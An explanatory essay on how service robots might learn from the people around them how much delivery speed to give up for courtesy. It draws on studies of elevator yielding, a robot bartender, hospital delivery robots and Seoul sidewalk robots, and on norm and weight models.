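# How service robots can learn from the people they serve when to put manners before efficiency

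## What does a robot trade when it puts efficiency before manners?

Service robots do useful work outside the assembly line, such as carrying parcels and meals, cleaning floors or fetching supplies in a hospital. The international vocabulary standard for robotics, reproduced in the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* (2025), defines a service robot as one "that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". The federation classes delivery robots as professional robots, which need a trained operator, and household floor cleaners as consumer robots. Many service robots work among customers, co-workers and passers-by, where the quickest way to finish a job is sometimes rude or unfair to somebody. One proposal is for the robot to learn from the people around it how to balance speed against manners.

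In Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), the roboticist AJung Moon described a robot that leaves an office mailroom with a package marked urgent for the boss upstairs. It drives down the hall at full speed and finds a person already waiting for the elevator, which has room for only one of them. The robot can board first, ask the person to take the next ride, or wait. Moon co-founded the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that asked people what the robot should do and used their answers to program a robot in a pilot study of 2012 and 2013. *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?*, the initiative's invitation to take part in its survey, gives safety as the reason the two cannot ride together.

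The scene has since become ordinary. In *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) staged it with Neubie, a robot about 70 centimetres tall that already makes commercial deliveries in South Korea. They told participants that the elevator's weight limit allowed one person or one robot per ride. They chose elevators because people queue for them at lunch and dinner, when delivery robots need them too.

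Efficiency means how quickly and cheaply the robot completes its task. A robot that yields at the elevator delays the delivery to the customer upstairs by one ride. It can avoid that delay by cutting in line, but this disadvantages someone who merely happens to be there. Kim and colleagues build their study on this distinction between customers and bystanders.

The elevator example shows how politeness differs from fairness, though the two are easy to confuse. In the standard account of politeness, by the linguists Brown and Levinson, people want to be free from imposition and want others to like and approve of them (as summarised by Coelho et al., 2026). A polite speaker respects both wants. A robot that orders the waiting person to step aside imposes on them, and one that rolls past as if nobody stood there disregards their wish to be liked and approved of. How serious the offence is depends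 on the size of the imposition, the social distance between the parties and which of them has more power. Fairness concerns who gets what, in this case the next ride. A robot can be polite but unfair if it says "please" and "thank you" while taking someone else's place, or fair but rude if it lets the person board but barks at them to hurry up.

Social appropriateness is how acceptable people find an action in its setting. Researchers typically estimate it from human judgements of what a robot does, according to *StARS* (2026), a paper on choosing socially appropriate robot actions. Its units therefore differ from those of efficiency. *Look Further* (2026), a study of robots passing people in residential buildings, measured efficiency by how long participants took to walk a stretch, relative to their normal pace, and politeness by questionnaire items on a seven-point scale. A designer cannot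 tell from these measurements how many seconds a point of politeness is worth. The study also measured the pedestrians' efficiency rather than the robot's, and one participant said that a robot moving out of the way gave a sense of efficiency. Manners only sometimes take extra time, and those are the difficult cases.

Politeness can also do harm. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, observe that service robots are usually designed to be polite and submissive, which may interfere with tasks that need timely action, such as food delivery. A robot that always gives way in a busy lobby may regularly deliver lunches cold.

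### Norms, preferences and values

Why should the person at the elevator have a claim to the next ride at all? The answer lies in a social norm, and the proposal depends on what exactly that is. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction to perform an action, or not to perform it. To specify one takes five pieces of information:

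- the community in which the norm holds;
- the context that calls for it;
- the action it concerns;
- how strongly members of the community demand the action of each other;
- its prevalence, meaning how far they in fact comply.

For the elevator, the community might be the people who work in the building, the context might be waiting for a car that cannot take everyone, and the action might be boarding in order of arrival. People's reactions to someone who pushes in would show the strength of the demand, and how rarely anyone pushes in would show the prevalence.

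Norms that people strongly demand of each other are usually also widely followed, but not always. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, note that demand sometimes stays strong while a practice is already declining, and that many people may follow a norm that nobody demands very strongly if doing so benefits them. So a robot that only counted how many people follow a norm would have an unreliable measure of how much they mind when someone breaks it.

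A norm also differs from a preference in that people demand it of each other. In an example from both of Malle's papers, many coffee shop customers take milk, but nobody insists that others do, so taking milk is a widespread preference. Getting in line to order is a norm because people do it and expect the next customer to do it too. The 2019 paper adds the example of a seaside kiosk in hot weather, with a long line in front and customers eating ice cream nearby. A robot that learned only by observing how often people did things would record both waiting and eating as common, and miss that only waiting in line is a norm. The clues are that waiting inconveniences the person who waits, that it benefits others, that people do it in much the same way, and that someone chides the customer who cuts in.

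If the robot's software treats the person's place in line as a preference, it weighs one person's wish to ride now against the boss's wish to have the package now, and the boss may well win. Treating it as a norm gives everyone who uses the building a stake in the outcome, including people who are not present.

Values are broader than either. Malle and colleagues give fairness, freedom and dignity as examples, and say that a value typically governs a larger class of actions across a wider range of contexts. A value alone rarely determines what a robot should do at a particular door. Fairness could favour boarding in order of arrival, but it could also favour a latecomer in a wheelchair who cannot take the stairs. A robot that has to move or stay put within a few seconds needs something more specific, such as a norm.

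### Weights, trade-off rates and constraints

Even when a robot knows that a norm applies, it must also consider how urgent its package is. Engineers commonly handle such conflicts with weights, which are numbers that set how much each consideration counts when the robot compares possible actions. Suppose that, for the people in this office, each minute's delay to an urgent package counts as one unit of harm, and pushing ahead of a waiting person counts as six. The robot should wait if boarding second would delay the package by four minutes, but if the delay would be nine minutes, it should board first, preferably with an apology.

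The decision in this example depends on the ratio of the two weights, so multiplying both by ten would not change any choice. This ratio is the trade-off rate, which here is six minutes of delay for each act of pushing in. The rate can change with the errand even if nobody's view of manners does. For routine mail, a minute's delay might count for a tenth as much, and the office would then accept up to an hour's delay before it wanted the robot to push in.

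A constraint, unlike a trade-off, rules out an action however much efficiency it would gain. Kim and colleagues set their robot's speed at 0.8 metres per second for the safety of the people waiting at the elevator, in line with industrial safety standards. The robot would not have approached faster however urgent the order was. The household rules in *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots' social intelligence, are also constraints. They govern where the robot may go, what it may do at a given hour, how it may use things and how it should treat particular people. The robot passes only if it reaches its goal without breaking the rule.

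A very large weight can look like a constraint in daily use because it outweighs nearly everything else, but the two differ in extreme cases. A robot with a weight of six hundred on pushing in will still push in once the delay exceeds ten hours, whereas a constraint would keep it waiting. Constraints are useful for safety, but a robot forbidden to board an elevator ahead of anyone who is waiting could stand in a crowded lobby for the whole lunch hour.

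Malle and colleagues allow both fixed limits and trade-offs between norms. They describe prohibitions as limits that rule out courses of action without suggesting what to do instead. They also expect people to want a robot that can identify when breaking a norm is acceptable, as when someone lies to save a life, which requires it to compare the norms' strengths. As a safeguard, they allow for a hard threshold on the scale of demand, past which the robot must consult a supervisor before it trades any norm away.

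### The proposal

In its strongest form, the proposal is that the people a service robot works among should determine how much speed it gives up for courtesy. They are the ones affected when a delivery is late or a robot pushes in. They also make this trade-off themselves whenever they are in a hurry and decide whether to hold a door. The designer's job is to build a robot that can learn their judgements and act on them. Those judgements may favour speed. If the people in a hospital want a robot carrying urgent medication to go first, it should learn to do so.

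Malle and colleagues treat efficiency as a social norm because of a technical difficulty. A conventional planning program assigns numerical rewards to outcomes and searches for the sequence of actions that collects the most reward. It can measure saved time or energy directly, and the meaning of a saved kilowatt-hour does not change from one day to the next. One could add a reward for politeness, but such rewards are often only symbolic and may change as customs do. Malle and colleagues therefore express efficiency in units of social demand, rather than manners in units of reward. "Be efficient" becomes one norm among others, on a scale from minus one for the strongest prohibitions to plus one for the strongest prescriptions. They suggest 0.3, a mild prescription, as an example value for efficiency.

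The robot then looks for the plan that reaches its goal with the smallest total penalty for broken norms. It gets no credit for following norms, because otherwise it would collect endless credit for everything it isn't doing wrong, such as crashing into objects. If the demand for waiting one's turn in the office were 0.7 (an invented figure), breaking that norm would carry a larger penalty than breaking the norm of efficiency, so the robot would let the person board.

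This does not solve the problem of units. Somebody still has to say how strongly the community wants speed compared with an orderly queue, and 0.3 is an illustration, not a measurement. A single number for "be efficient" also doesn't specify how much worse a delay becomes as it grows from one minute to twenty. But the reversal does turn the matter into something ordinary people can be asked about, since they are used to saying that one thing is more important than another. The 2020 paper states that a full test of its model was yet to come.

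Besides the balance between efficiency and manners, a robot would have to learn from people which norms their community has and how to recognise which of them apply in a given situation. Malle and colleagues describe a mistake for each of these three tasks, using a robot that assists nurses. The robot may misread the context, and a human teacher tells it that this is not the patient's room. It may lack a norm, such as the rule that collecting pain medication requires the chief physician's permission. Or it may know all the relevant norms but rank them wrongly, and enter through a patient's open door without first announcing itself. Only this third kind of mistake concerns the balance between efficiency and manners. At the elevator, the robot would make the first mistake if it failed to see that the person by the doors is waiting, the second if it had never learned that people here board in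 order of arrival, and the third if it knew both but boarded first because its parcel is urgent.

The experiments by Malle and colleagues mainly concern the existence of norms and their context. They showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a restaurant, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. The ten most frequent prescriptions for each of eight scenes made a list of 80, of which 70 appeared for only one scene. When another 100 people judged ready-made lists, they almost unanimously recognised the prescriptions that belonged to a scene. People evidently can tell a researcher what the norms of a place are. The evidence on the strength of norms is thinner. Several studies found substantial agreement on how to rank the words that express strength, with "suggested" near the weak end and "required"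 near the strong end. A robot could learn from such a ranking that a required act outranks a suggested one, but not how many minutes late an urgent parcel may be before the person at the elevator should give up the ride.

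## Why not let designers set the balance?

Designers can choose a trade-off rate themselves, which is quicker than asking a community for one. They have to deliver the robot with some setting anyway, and they know what the machine can do. How well their choices suit the people around the robot is partly an empirical question, and an experiment with a robot bartender provides some evidence.

### A bartender with two sets of rules

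In *Comparing Task-Based and Socially Intelligent Behaviour in a Robot Bartender*, Giuliani, Petrick and colleagues (2013) ran the same robot, a talking head with two industrial arms, under two sets of rules. Under the very short task-only set, the robot asks for a customer's order if it doesn't have it, and serves the drink if it has the order but hasn't yet filled it. The rules don't specify whom to serve first, so the first customer to order may be the last one served.

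The designers based the socially intelligent rules on observations of human bartenders. Under these rules, the robot speaks only to customers who are seeking its attention and deals with them in order of arrival. It acknowledges every order and serves people who arrive together as a group. It nods to newcomers, then finishes serving the customers it is already with.

Forty people from university departments outside the robotics group each ordered a drink, half from each version. Two confederates of the researchers played the other customers, one arriving with the participant and the other after the participant had ordered. In the task-only script, the robot serves the latecomer first and the participant last. In the socially intelligent script, it nods at the latecomer, serves the pair, and then thanks the latecomer for waiting. The researchers took timings and counts from the robot's logs.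 Participants also rated how human-like, lively, likeable, intelligent and safe they expected the robot to be, and then how it had seemed.

The socially intelligent version served its first drink after 46 seconds on average, against 56 for the task-only version. The researchers think this is because its rules set a stricter sequence for taking and serving orders. Its conversations took more turns (15.5 against 11), but the total time did not differ significantly. The version by itself also made no significant difference on any of the five rating scales, which surprised the researchers. German-speaking participants did find the task-only robot less lively, and there were weaker signs that they liked it less and thought it less intelligent.

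The robot's more basic problems may have hidden any effect of its manners. It asked for orders about seven times per trial, although there were only three customers, and participants liked it less the more often it asked. *Two People Walk Into a Bar* (Foster, Gaschler and colleagues, 2012), which reported an earlier test of the bartender with 31 people, found that satisfaction depended most on whether people got their drinks and how efficiently the conversation went. The later experiment could also have missed a moderate effect because it had only twenty people per version and nobody could compare the two.

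This is a fairly good result for designers. They watched people, turned what they saw into rules, and got manners that added no measurable time. But because courtesy didn't slow the service down, we can't learn much from the experiment about cases in which it would. The rules also don't specify how much courtesy the robot should give up for a given gain in speed. For example, they make no exception for a customer who is about to miss a train, whom a human bartender might serve out of turn.

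The logs also showed that the robot served women more slowly than men, although nobody had written that into either set of rules. The first drink took an average of 58.5 seconds for women and 48.4 for men, and the robot had to ask for orders more often in the trials with women. Giuliani and colleagues suspect the cause was the vision system, which its developers had trained mainly on men. Only twelve of the participants were women, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, designers can evidently affect who gets served promptly through choices that look purely technical.

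### Egoism and altruism as numbers

The bartender's rules leave the balance between speed and manners implicit. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it down as numbers. Their robot has to join two people who are in conversation. It learns how in a simulation, by reinforcement learning: a program tries out many movements and gradually settles on those that earn the most reward. The designers decide what earns reward, in this case with the formula

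R = wₑ(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ + w₄R₄) + wₐw₅R₅

The terms in brackets concern the robot's own goal. R₁ and R₂ reward a path that brings it into a suitable place in the group, R₃ deducts for the time it takes, and R₄ is a bonus for arriving within the time allowed. R₅ deducts for displacing the other members of the group. Each term has its own weight, and Gao and colleagues also put an "egoism" weight, wₑ, on the robot's goal and an "altruism" weight, wₐ, on its effect on others.

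Under the formula, sparing the group one unit of disturbance is worth wₐw₅ / (wₑw₃) units of time, other things being equal. Suppose, using invented values, that wₑ and w₃ are both 1, wₐ is 2, w₅ is 3, and the simulation counts time in seconds. The robot would then take up to six extra seconds to avoid one unit of disturbance. If the designers doubled the altruism weight, it would take up to twelve.

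Gao and colleagues do not report the values they used. Twenty engineering students watched videos of simulated approaches, and twelve participants stood in a group while a real Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, approached. Both groups rated the learned behaviour as more polite, more sociable and less rude than that of an older model, in which simulated social forces steer the robot directly. So a robot with hand-set weights can move in a way that people find courteous. But the study did not compare different settings, so nobody knows whether participants would have preferred another ratio.

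The names of the two weights are also a little misleading. One of the forces behind R₁ keeps the robot out of other people's personal space. This is a matter of manners, but it counts as egoism because it is inside the brackets. A designer who turned down the egoism weight to make the robot more considerate would also weaken this force.

### Are such numbers arbitrary?

In *Relational Enhancement*, Wilson, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) doubt that anyone can assign numbers like these properly. They imagine a robot, Walter, and a man, Oscar, who have to clear a football field of balls before another team arrives. Walter collects the white balls and Oscar the orange ones. Walter finishes early and detects an orange ball nearby, while Oscar is at the other end of the field. Walter could save time by picking it up. But that might make Oscar feel slow or useless, which could matter more than speed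 if there is plenty of time and less if the other team is about to arrive.

A designer could assign a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to speed, Oscar's dignity, the mood in the team and consideration for the next team. Wilson and colleagues accept that designers can often find numbers that make a program's decisions match people's, but they object that these numbers, including those in their own work, tend to be fairly arbitrary. For example, Wilson and Scheutz's earlier model simulated people's judgements about sacrificing one person to save several, but it had no systematic values for acting with empathy or for helping someone feel competent.

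They also think it unlikely that any one set of utilities would be valid in all scenarios, because what matters most varies by occasion. In their view, rules don't remove the difficulty either. A robot can check each action against a list of prohibitions, but when every available action breaks one, it still needs utilities to choose between those actions.

These objections apply to some weights but not all. A weight is arbitrary if nobody can justify it, as when a designer simply makes up a rate of six minutes' delay for each act of pushing in. If the rate summarises answers from people in the building, it has a justification, though possibly a weak one. The point about scenarios applies only to a weight that stays the same everywhere, and a weight can instead depend on the errand, as when an office tolerates more delay for routine mail than for an urgent parcel.

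Some differences between scenarios don't require different weights. If Walter picks up one stray orange ball, Oscar's dignity hardly suffers, but if Walter does half of Oscar's work, Oscar may well mind. A robot that could estimate how much dignity was at stake could apply the same weight in both cases and still act differently. Wilson and colleagues' argument against fixed weights is therefore most convincing when the robot has only a crude description of the situation.

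Wilson and colleagues' warning does not settle whether designers or users should set the balance. Designers can draw up a table of weights for different situations, and a robot that learned its weights in an office would make the mistake they warn of if it applied them in a hospital. The advantage of learning is that it can fill in the table for places the designers have never seen.

One worry raised by Wilson and colleagues also applies to learned weights. Walter loses a moment whenever it asks Oscar's permission to help, but after many such requests Oscar may trust it with more delicate work. A person judging a single act may leave out this later benefit, just as a designer may. The researchers suggest that robots should also follow explicit social norms and simulate the effects of repeating an action many times, but they had not yet implemented either suggestion.

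### One robot on different hospital wards

Some evidence from a hospital suggests that the same robot can suit one group of people and not another. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied how hospital staff worked with an autonomous delivery robot and found that this differed dramatically between the medical and post-partum units. According to *Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric Rehabilitation through In-situ Design* (2017), staff who rejected the robot did so because it interrupted and distracted them during higher-priority tasks. In an interview for Scienceline's *artificial emotional intelligence* (2013), Forlizzi described caregivers on a cancer ward who kicked and cursed at a transport robot that people elsewhere decorated and serenaded.

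Summarizing the study in *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot explains that the post-partum staff had fewer critical situations and less need to do several things at once. Someone was also always there to load the linen. The staff came to see the robot as a useful and necessary colleague.

If a designer had set a single rate for how much delay the robot should accept to avoid interrupting someone, it would probably have been wrong for at least one of these units. A nurse with a patient in crisis can spare less attention than one on a calmer ward. But manners explain only part of the difference between the units, because the medical units also lacked an extra person to load the robot, and changing the rate would not have fixed that.

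The robot's manufacturer, Aethon, used the findings to improve the robot's design, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*. So designers can learn from users without a robot that learns, but they do it slowly, and the redesigned robot may go to hospitals that nobody has studied. What works in one hospital does not carry over directly to another unless workflow and resources are comparable, according to *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026).

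### Sidewalks where people make way

Hospital staff can complain to the management that brought the robot in, but pedestrians have no such connection with the company whose robot they meet. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours in two Seoul districts where delivery robots share the sidewalk with the public. They walked alongside the robots and interviewed operators, shop staff and people who work on the street.

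Cheon and Shin found that pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction, while the robots kept to their course. If someone stood in the way, the robot honked or played a polite recorded voice that said, "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass." They call this pattern robot privilege, and it shows that a robot can be polite but unfair.

The robots went around dogs, signs, boxes and other robots without making a sound. One robot honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor absorbed in a phone, but silently went around a barking dog. So the robots could go around obstacles at least some of the time. Cheon and Shin conclude that the design assumes people can and should move.

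The fieldwork shows what can happen when those who run a service also decide how it treats bystanders. The robot company wants its deliveries to arrive, and most of the participating shops valued the publicity above all. The government exempts the robots from traffic laws that would otherwise keep them off the street, and treats the districts as a showcase. None of these parties is inconvenienced when a pedestrian has to step aside. Reactions to the robots also differed between the two districts. Hurried office workers in the business district nearly collided with them, while families and older people in the more residential one often stopped to look. Some shop owners adjusted the service themselves, though crudely, by not accepting robot orders when they were busy.

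The pedestrians' own preferences are less clear. Many passers-by called the robots cute, and people who worked near them every day praised them with a Korean word that roughly means "admirable". Some might have said the robot should go first if anyone had asked. The study is qualitative, so it cannot give a reliable figure for how often each side gave way, and both districts were official test areas. Human operators discreetly followed the robots and could adjust their route and speed, so onlookers could not always tell whether software or a person was in control.

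A robot that learned only by counting what people do could reach the wrong conclusion here, as at the seaside kiosk, because many people who step aside may only be reacting to the horn.

### What designers do better

People can plan around a robot that behaves the same way every day. A driver in Seoul told Cheon and Shin that two robots come past together at lunchtime, so the driver moves a cart out of their way then. Wilson and colleagues expect any consistent behaviour to build trust, whether Walter always asks before helping or never helps at all, because Oscar can then predict what Walter will do. A robot that revised its weights after every complaint would lose this advantage.

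A fixed balance is also easier to test before the robot goes into service. In the office with the elevator, designers could check that the robot waits when this would delay it by four minutes and boards first when the delay would be nine. If the robot then keeps learning, it may no longer behave as it did in those tests. This is a reason not to change the weights continually, but it has little bearing on whether designers should choose them. A company could collect people's answers first, freeze the resulting weights, and then run the same tests.

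Learning the balance from employees also makes it harder to say who is accountable. Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026), who studied robots in hospital nursing, count accountability among the challenges that designs must address before robots can play a larger part in patient care. If a robot lets visitors board the elevator while a patient waits for medication, somebody should have to answer for it. It is fairly clear whom to ask when a designer chose the weights, but when they came from the answers of two hundred employees, each employee can blame the others. The company could still be responsible, since it decided to use their answers, but it would have to accept this explicitly.

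Designers can also protect people whom a local majority would slight, such as a wheelchair user whose slow boarding annoys everyone else in the building. But they do not always notice who needs protecting. The bartender's vision system made women wait longer for their drinks, which its developers presumably never intended.

### Limits from designers, balance from users

Much of the case for designers still holds if they set limits and let the people around the robot choose the balance within them. For the elevator, designers might forbid the robot to exceed a safe speed or to board ahead of a wheelchair user. They might also require the trade-off rate to stay between two and twenty minutes of delay for each act of pushing in, so that no workplace could teach the robot to ignore the queue altogether. The people in the office could then settle on six minutes, and a hospital might choose three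 for urgent medication.

Designers could still test such a robot in advance. When it compares actions by adding up weighted penalties, each total changes linearly with the trade-off rate, so an action that is best at both ends of the permitted range is also best everywhere in between. If waiting would take one minute, the robot waits at both ends of the range, and if it would take half an hour, the robot pushes in at both ends. The users' choices affect what the robot does only when the delay is between two and twenty minutes, so designers need to examine those cases more closely.

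Wilson and colleagues' football field example is a simple version of the same arrangement. A designer requires Walter to ask before helping, and Oscar decides the details. He might reply that Walter can help at any time, or that it can help but must pick up the orange balls more slowly to avoid scuffing them.

The mixed arrangement leaves designers with considerable power. If they allowed only rates between five and seven minutes, they would in effect be setting the balance themselves. They also choose how the robot behaves before anyone has given an answer, and which considerations it takes into account. Gao and colleagues' formula penalises the robot for pushing people around, but it has no term for interrupting their conversation, so someone who minded the interruption could not correct this by changing the weights.

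## What do people say a delivery robot should do at an elevator?

In a pilot study, the Open Roboethics initiative asked only eight people what a delivery robot should do at an elevator, instead of leaving the choice to a designer. The group presented the work at the We Robot conferences of 2012 and 2013, and Moon described it in Robohub a year later.

### Twelve scenes and four answers

The online survey described twelve versions of the scene. The person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair. They were either inside the elevator already or still waiting for it, and the robot's mail was either urgent or ordinary. For each combination, respondents ranked four things the robot could do:

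- yield, saying "Go ahead. I will ride the next one";
- stand by the elevator and do nothing;
- refuse to yield, say that it has urgent mail, ask the person to get out, and take the elevator;
- tell the person that it is on an urgent errand and ask whether they are in a hurry.

When the mail was urgent, the respondents ranked talking to the person first and doing nothing last. This held for all three kinds of person, inside or outside the elevator. When the mail was ordinary, they wanted the robot to yield, whoever the person was, and ranked refusing last.

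The wheelchair made no difference, which is a little surprising. Moon had expected that a wheelchair user already in the elevator, who can't take the stairs, might feel no obligation to get out for a robot. The respondents may well have agreed with her. A robot that asks leaves the wheelchair user free to say no, so asking can be right whoever is in the elevator, even if people would want the conversation to end differently for a wheelchair user.

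The survey had only eight respondents. Even if they were a random sample and had all agreed, up to three in ten people in the wider population could think otherwise, by the usual statistical standard. The wording may also have biased the results. Moon gives one version of each behaviour, in which the robot mentions an urgent errand both when it refuses and when it asks a question. If the survey used the same words in the scenes with ordinary mail, the robot would have been lying in two of the four options, and that alone could have led respondents to prefer that it yield.

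### What the robot learned

The researchers used the rankings to train a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, at the University of British Columbia. The learning program tried behaviours in each scene and received a reward after every attempt. The largest positive reward went to the behaviour respondents considered most appropriate, and the largest negative one to the behaviour they considered least appropriate. Training continued until the program consistently chose the top-ranked behaviour. In use, the robot matched its situation to the closest of the twelve scenes and did what respondents had favoured there.

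The Open Roboethics initiative told prospective respondents that their answers would directly affect how a robot behaves. Using answers this way was new, and it worked, but the learning itself added little. The survey had already identified the best action for each scene, so a programmer could have built the same robot by copying twelve answers into a table. Going by Moon's summary, two rules would be enough: talk if the mail is urgent, and yield if it isn't.

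The robot did not learn how much weight to give speed or courtesy, because the rewards only encoded the order in which people had ranked the actions. This is a problem in scenes that nobody was asked about, such as when three people are waiting, or when the mail is due in an hour and so is neither urgent nor quite ordinary. The robot would do what it had learned for the most similar of its twelve scenes, but no respondent had said whether the difference mattered. Weights could also cover such cases, if someone could infer them from people's answers.

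For urgent mail, the favoured answer, asking the person at the door, also avoids the trade-off. Asking is polite and will often be enough, because someone with time to spare will let the robot in. But if the person says they are in a hurry too, the robot still can't tell whose need should come first. Asking also leaves the decision to that person, although the boss upstairs has a stake in it.

Moon suggests that making robots ethical may depend more on their ability to communicate and negotiate with the people they encounter than on principles that determine their decisions in advance. This is plausible but incomplete, because a robot that negotiates has to decide when to give in, which requires some estimate of how much a delay matters.

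The full rankings may be more informative than the top answer. In the urgent scenes, yielding and refusing must have taken the two middle places, but Moon doesn't report in which order. If respondents ranked yielding higher, they thought the person's place mattered more than the urgent mail. Even then, the ranking would show only which of the two mattered more to them, since "urgent" could mean two minutes or twenty.

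### Asking, ordering and going first

In June 2023, Babel and colleagues tested whether people give way when a robot asks them to. Their online study had 335 participants, all native English speakers, with an average age of 42. Only 7 percent had any experience with robots. Participants watched first-person videos and were asked to imagine that they were short of time, had heavy shopping with them and lived in a high-rise with one small elevator, which could take either them or the robot. The robot was a computer-generated humanoid, about 1.6 metres tall, with a food delivery on its back.

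Before each encounter, participants read a short text saying either that the robot's programming made it submissive and it would give priority to humans, or that it was dominant and would not always do so. In the first encounter, the robot said nothing. In the second, it either asked, "Would you please let me go first?", or ordered, "Let me go first!", and in both cases added that it had to deliver the food before it got cold. Participants then decided who should take the elevator. If they let the robot go, they had to wait 30 seconds, a delay the researchers included so that generosity would require some sacrifice. The video then showed the robot either boarding or waiting, sometimes against the participant's decision.

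In each of six groups of 50 to 60 people, between 34 and 48 percent let the robot go first when it was silent. After it spoke, between 50 and 83 percent did. The highest figure came from people who expected a dominant robot and received a polite request. Among people who expected a submissive robot and received the same request, 62 percent of one group and 68 percent of another let it go first.

Babel and colleagues conclude that expectations may matter more than what the robot says. The evidence is mixed, since the difference between 83 and 68 percent was not statistically significant, but the difference between 83 and 62 percent was. The group with the highest figure had also already seen the robot board first in the silent encounter, so some of them may have let it board first because they thought it would anyway.

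Requests were somewhat more effective than orders in all three comparisons, but not significantly so. But participants found the robot that gave orders less polite, trusted it less and felt more reactance, the irritation that comes from a threat to one's freedom to choose. A robot that learned only from whether people step aside would therefore have little evidence that it should say "please". The horn on the Seoul sidewalks raises the same problem.

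Participants also accepted the robot less if it boarded first than if it waited. The researchers had predicted that a polite request would reduce the offence when a supposedly submissive robot went first, but they found no significant effect. The angriest participants had decided to go first themselves and then watched the robot board. Their reactance was roughly twice that of people who had agreed to wait. A robot that asks should evidently be prepared to accept a refusal, a condition the Open Roboethics survey did not specify when it offered asking as an option.

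People were less generous to the robot than they thought they would be to a human. In three of the four groups that expected a submissive robot, significantly more participants said they would give way to a human courier who behaved the same way: 72 percent against 50 for the robot, 76 against 56, and 86 against 68. However, they saw the robot on video and had to wait for it, whereas they only imagined the courier, which may have made it easier to say they would give way.

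Babel and colleagues suggest that society might need to change how people think of service robots, because robots that always come last can't do their jobs well. People would then be adapting to the robot, which reverses the proposal that robots learn manners from the people they serve. If a two-sentence text can change how many people give way, a building's management could also skew what the robot learns by putting up a notice about its assertive new robot, waiting a month, and then collecting more favourable answers. The researchers are cautious about their suggestion. They want safeguards for older people and people who can't stand for long, and they think a person should perhaps always be able to refuse a robot without feeling ashamed.

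### The person at the door and the person upstairs

Kim and colleagues also asked the customer waiting for the delivery, which neither of those studies did. They ran their experiment in South Korea and submitted it for publication in November 2025. Each of the 30 participants (18 men and 12 women, average age about 27) took both roles, meeting the robot three times as a bystander on the ground floor and ordering something from it four times as a customer in an office. A researcher steered the robot by remote control.

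In the bystander trials, the robot behaved in one of three ways. When it yielded, it arrived first but let the participant board. When it cut in, the participant arrived first but the robot boarded. Under first come, first served, the participant arrived and boarded first. As customers, the same people watched one of these behaviours in a delivery app, in a clip filmed from the robot's point of view. In a fourth condition, the app showed only a progress indicator. Participants rated from one to seven how fast the process felt, how sociable the robot was and how acceptable they found it.

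| Role | Rating | Cutting in | Yielding | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Speed | 3.07 | 4.94 | 5.51 |
| Bystander | Sociability | 3.46 | 4.84 | 5.00 |
| Bystander | Acceptance | 4.10 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Customer | Speed | 5.74 | 5.26 | 5.43 |
| Customer | Sociability | 5.30 | 5.16 | 5.23 |
| Customer | Acceptance | 5.69 | 5.59 | 5.79 |

As bystanders, people rated cutting in significantly lower than the other two behaviours on all three scales. Their acceptance was still close to the middle of the scale, so they did not reject the robot outright. As customers, they rated the three behaviours similarly, with no significant differences.

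Kim and colleagues nonetheless conclude that both groups expect robots not to cut in line. The customers' ratings don't support this. Customers even rated the robot that cut in as marginally more sociable than the one that yielded, though a gap this small is probably chance. The researchers are more careful in their discussion, where they note that customers seemed to judge the service as a whole without paying much attention to how the robot handled the queue.

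Every clip lasted 35 seconds, and the food arrived at the same point whichever behaviour the robot showed. The experiment therefore shows how customers feel about a polite robot when its manners don't delay their food. It doesn't show whether they would mind waiting, and the difficult cases are those in which yielding makes lunch late.

The bystander trials also never had the robot arrive first and then take its turn. Kim and colleagues say that bystanders did not require the robot to yield, because first come, first served did as well as yielding, but the participant boarded first in both conditions. When the robot cut in, participants lost both their place and the next ride, so their low ratings could reflect a sense of unfairness, annoyance at being left behind, or both. A trial in which the robot arrived and boarded first would have separated the two. If people objected to that robot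 too, they would be asking for priority over robots, not just an orderly queue.

Customers did care about being able to see what was happening. When they saw only the progress indicator, they rated the speed at 4.40, well below their ratings for the three clips, although they waited just as long. Participants also drew diagrams of how their feelings changed during a delivery, and in 49 of the 90 diagrams the low point came while the robot was on its way. Many worried about whether it could navigate the building. These results suggest that showing customers the robot waiting its turn is an easy way to make its courtesy more acceptable to them. It is unclear whether this still works when the wait adds five minutes.

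### A company whose robots use the elevators every day

The Korean technology company Naver has delivery robots in its office building, 1784, and they ride in their own elevators. Its European research laboratory studies how robots could share ordinary elevators with employees. Employees would encounter these robots every day, which is a different problem from meeting an unfamiliar robot once in an experiment.

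Before the robots went into service, Colombino, Gallo and colleagues analysed about 16 hours of video from an elevator lobby at one of the company's laboratories. Their abstract, *Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation Across Dedicated and Shared Infrastructure*, reports that people follow a principle of first come, first served, but only weakly. Where one button calls several elevators, people drift towards the middle of the lobby and move to a door when its light indicates that it will open next. If the light is wrong, they cross to another door and may lose their place or have to renegotiate it.

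The norm that the other studies take for granted is clearest when there is a single elevator. In a lobby with four, a robot may be unable to tell who is first, and the people waiting may not agree either. Colombino and colleagues doubt that a robot should try to copy how people behave there, even if its cameras could follow it. When a robot appears socially competent, people are likely to expect more understanding than it has.

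*Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators* (Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) examines robots that behave recognisably like machines. The researchers acted out the elevator situation themselves, then ran an online survey. Respondents treated robots differently from humans when it came to distance and priority, and preferred machine-like behaviour to an imitation of human behaviour. *Investigating the Integration of Human-Like and Machine-Like Robot Behaviors* (Gallo, Bioche and colleagues, 2023) reports a later in-person experiment, in which a robot controlled by a hidden operator shared an elevator with a bystander during an office delivery.

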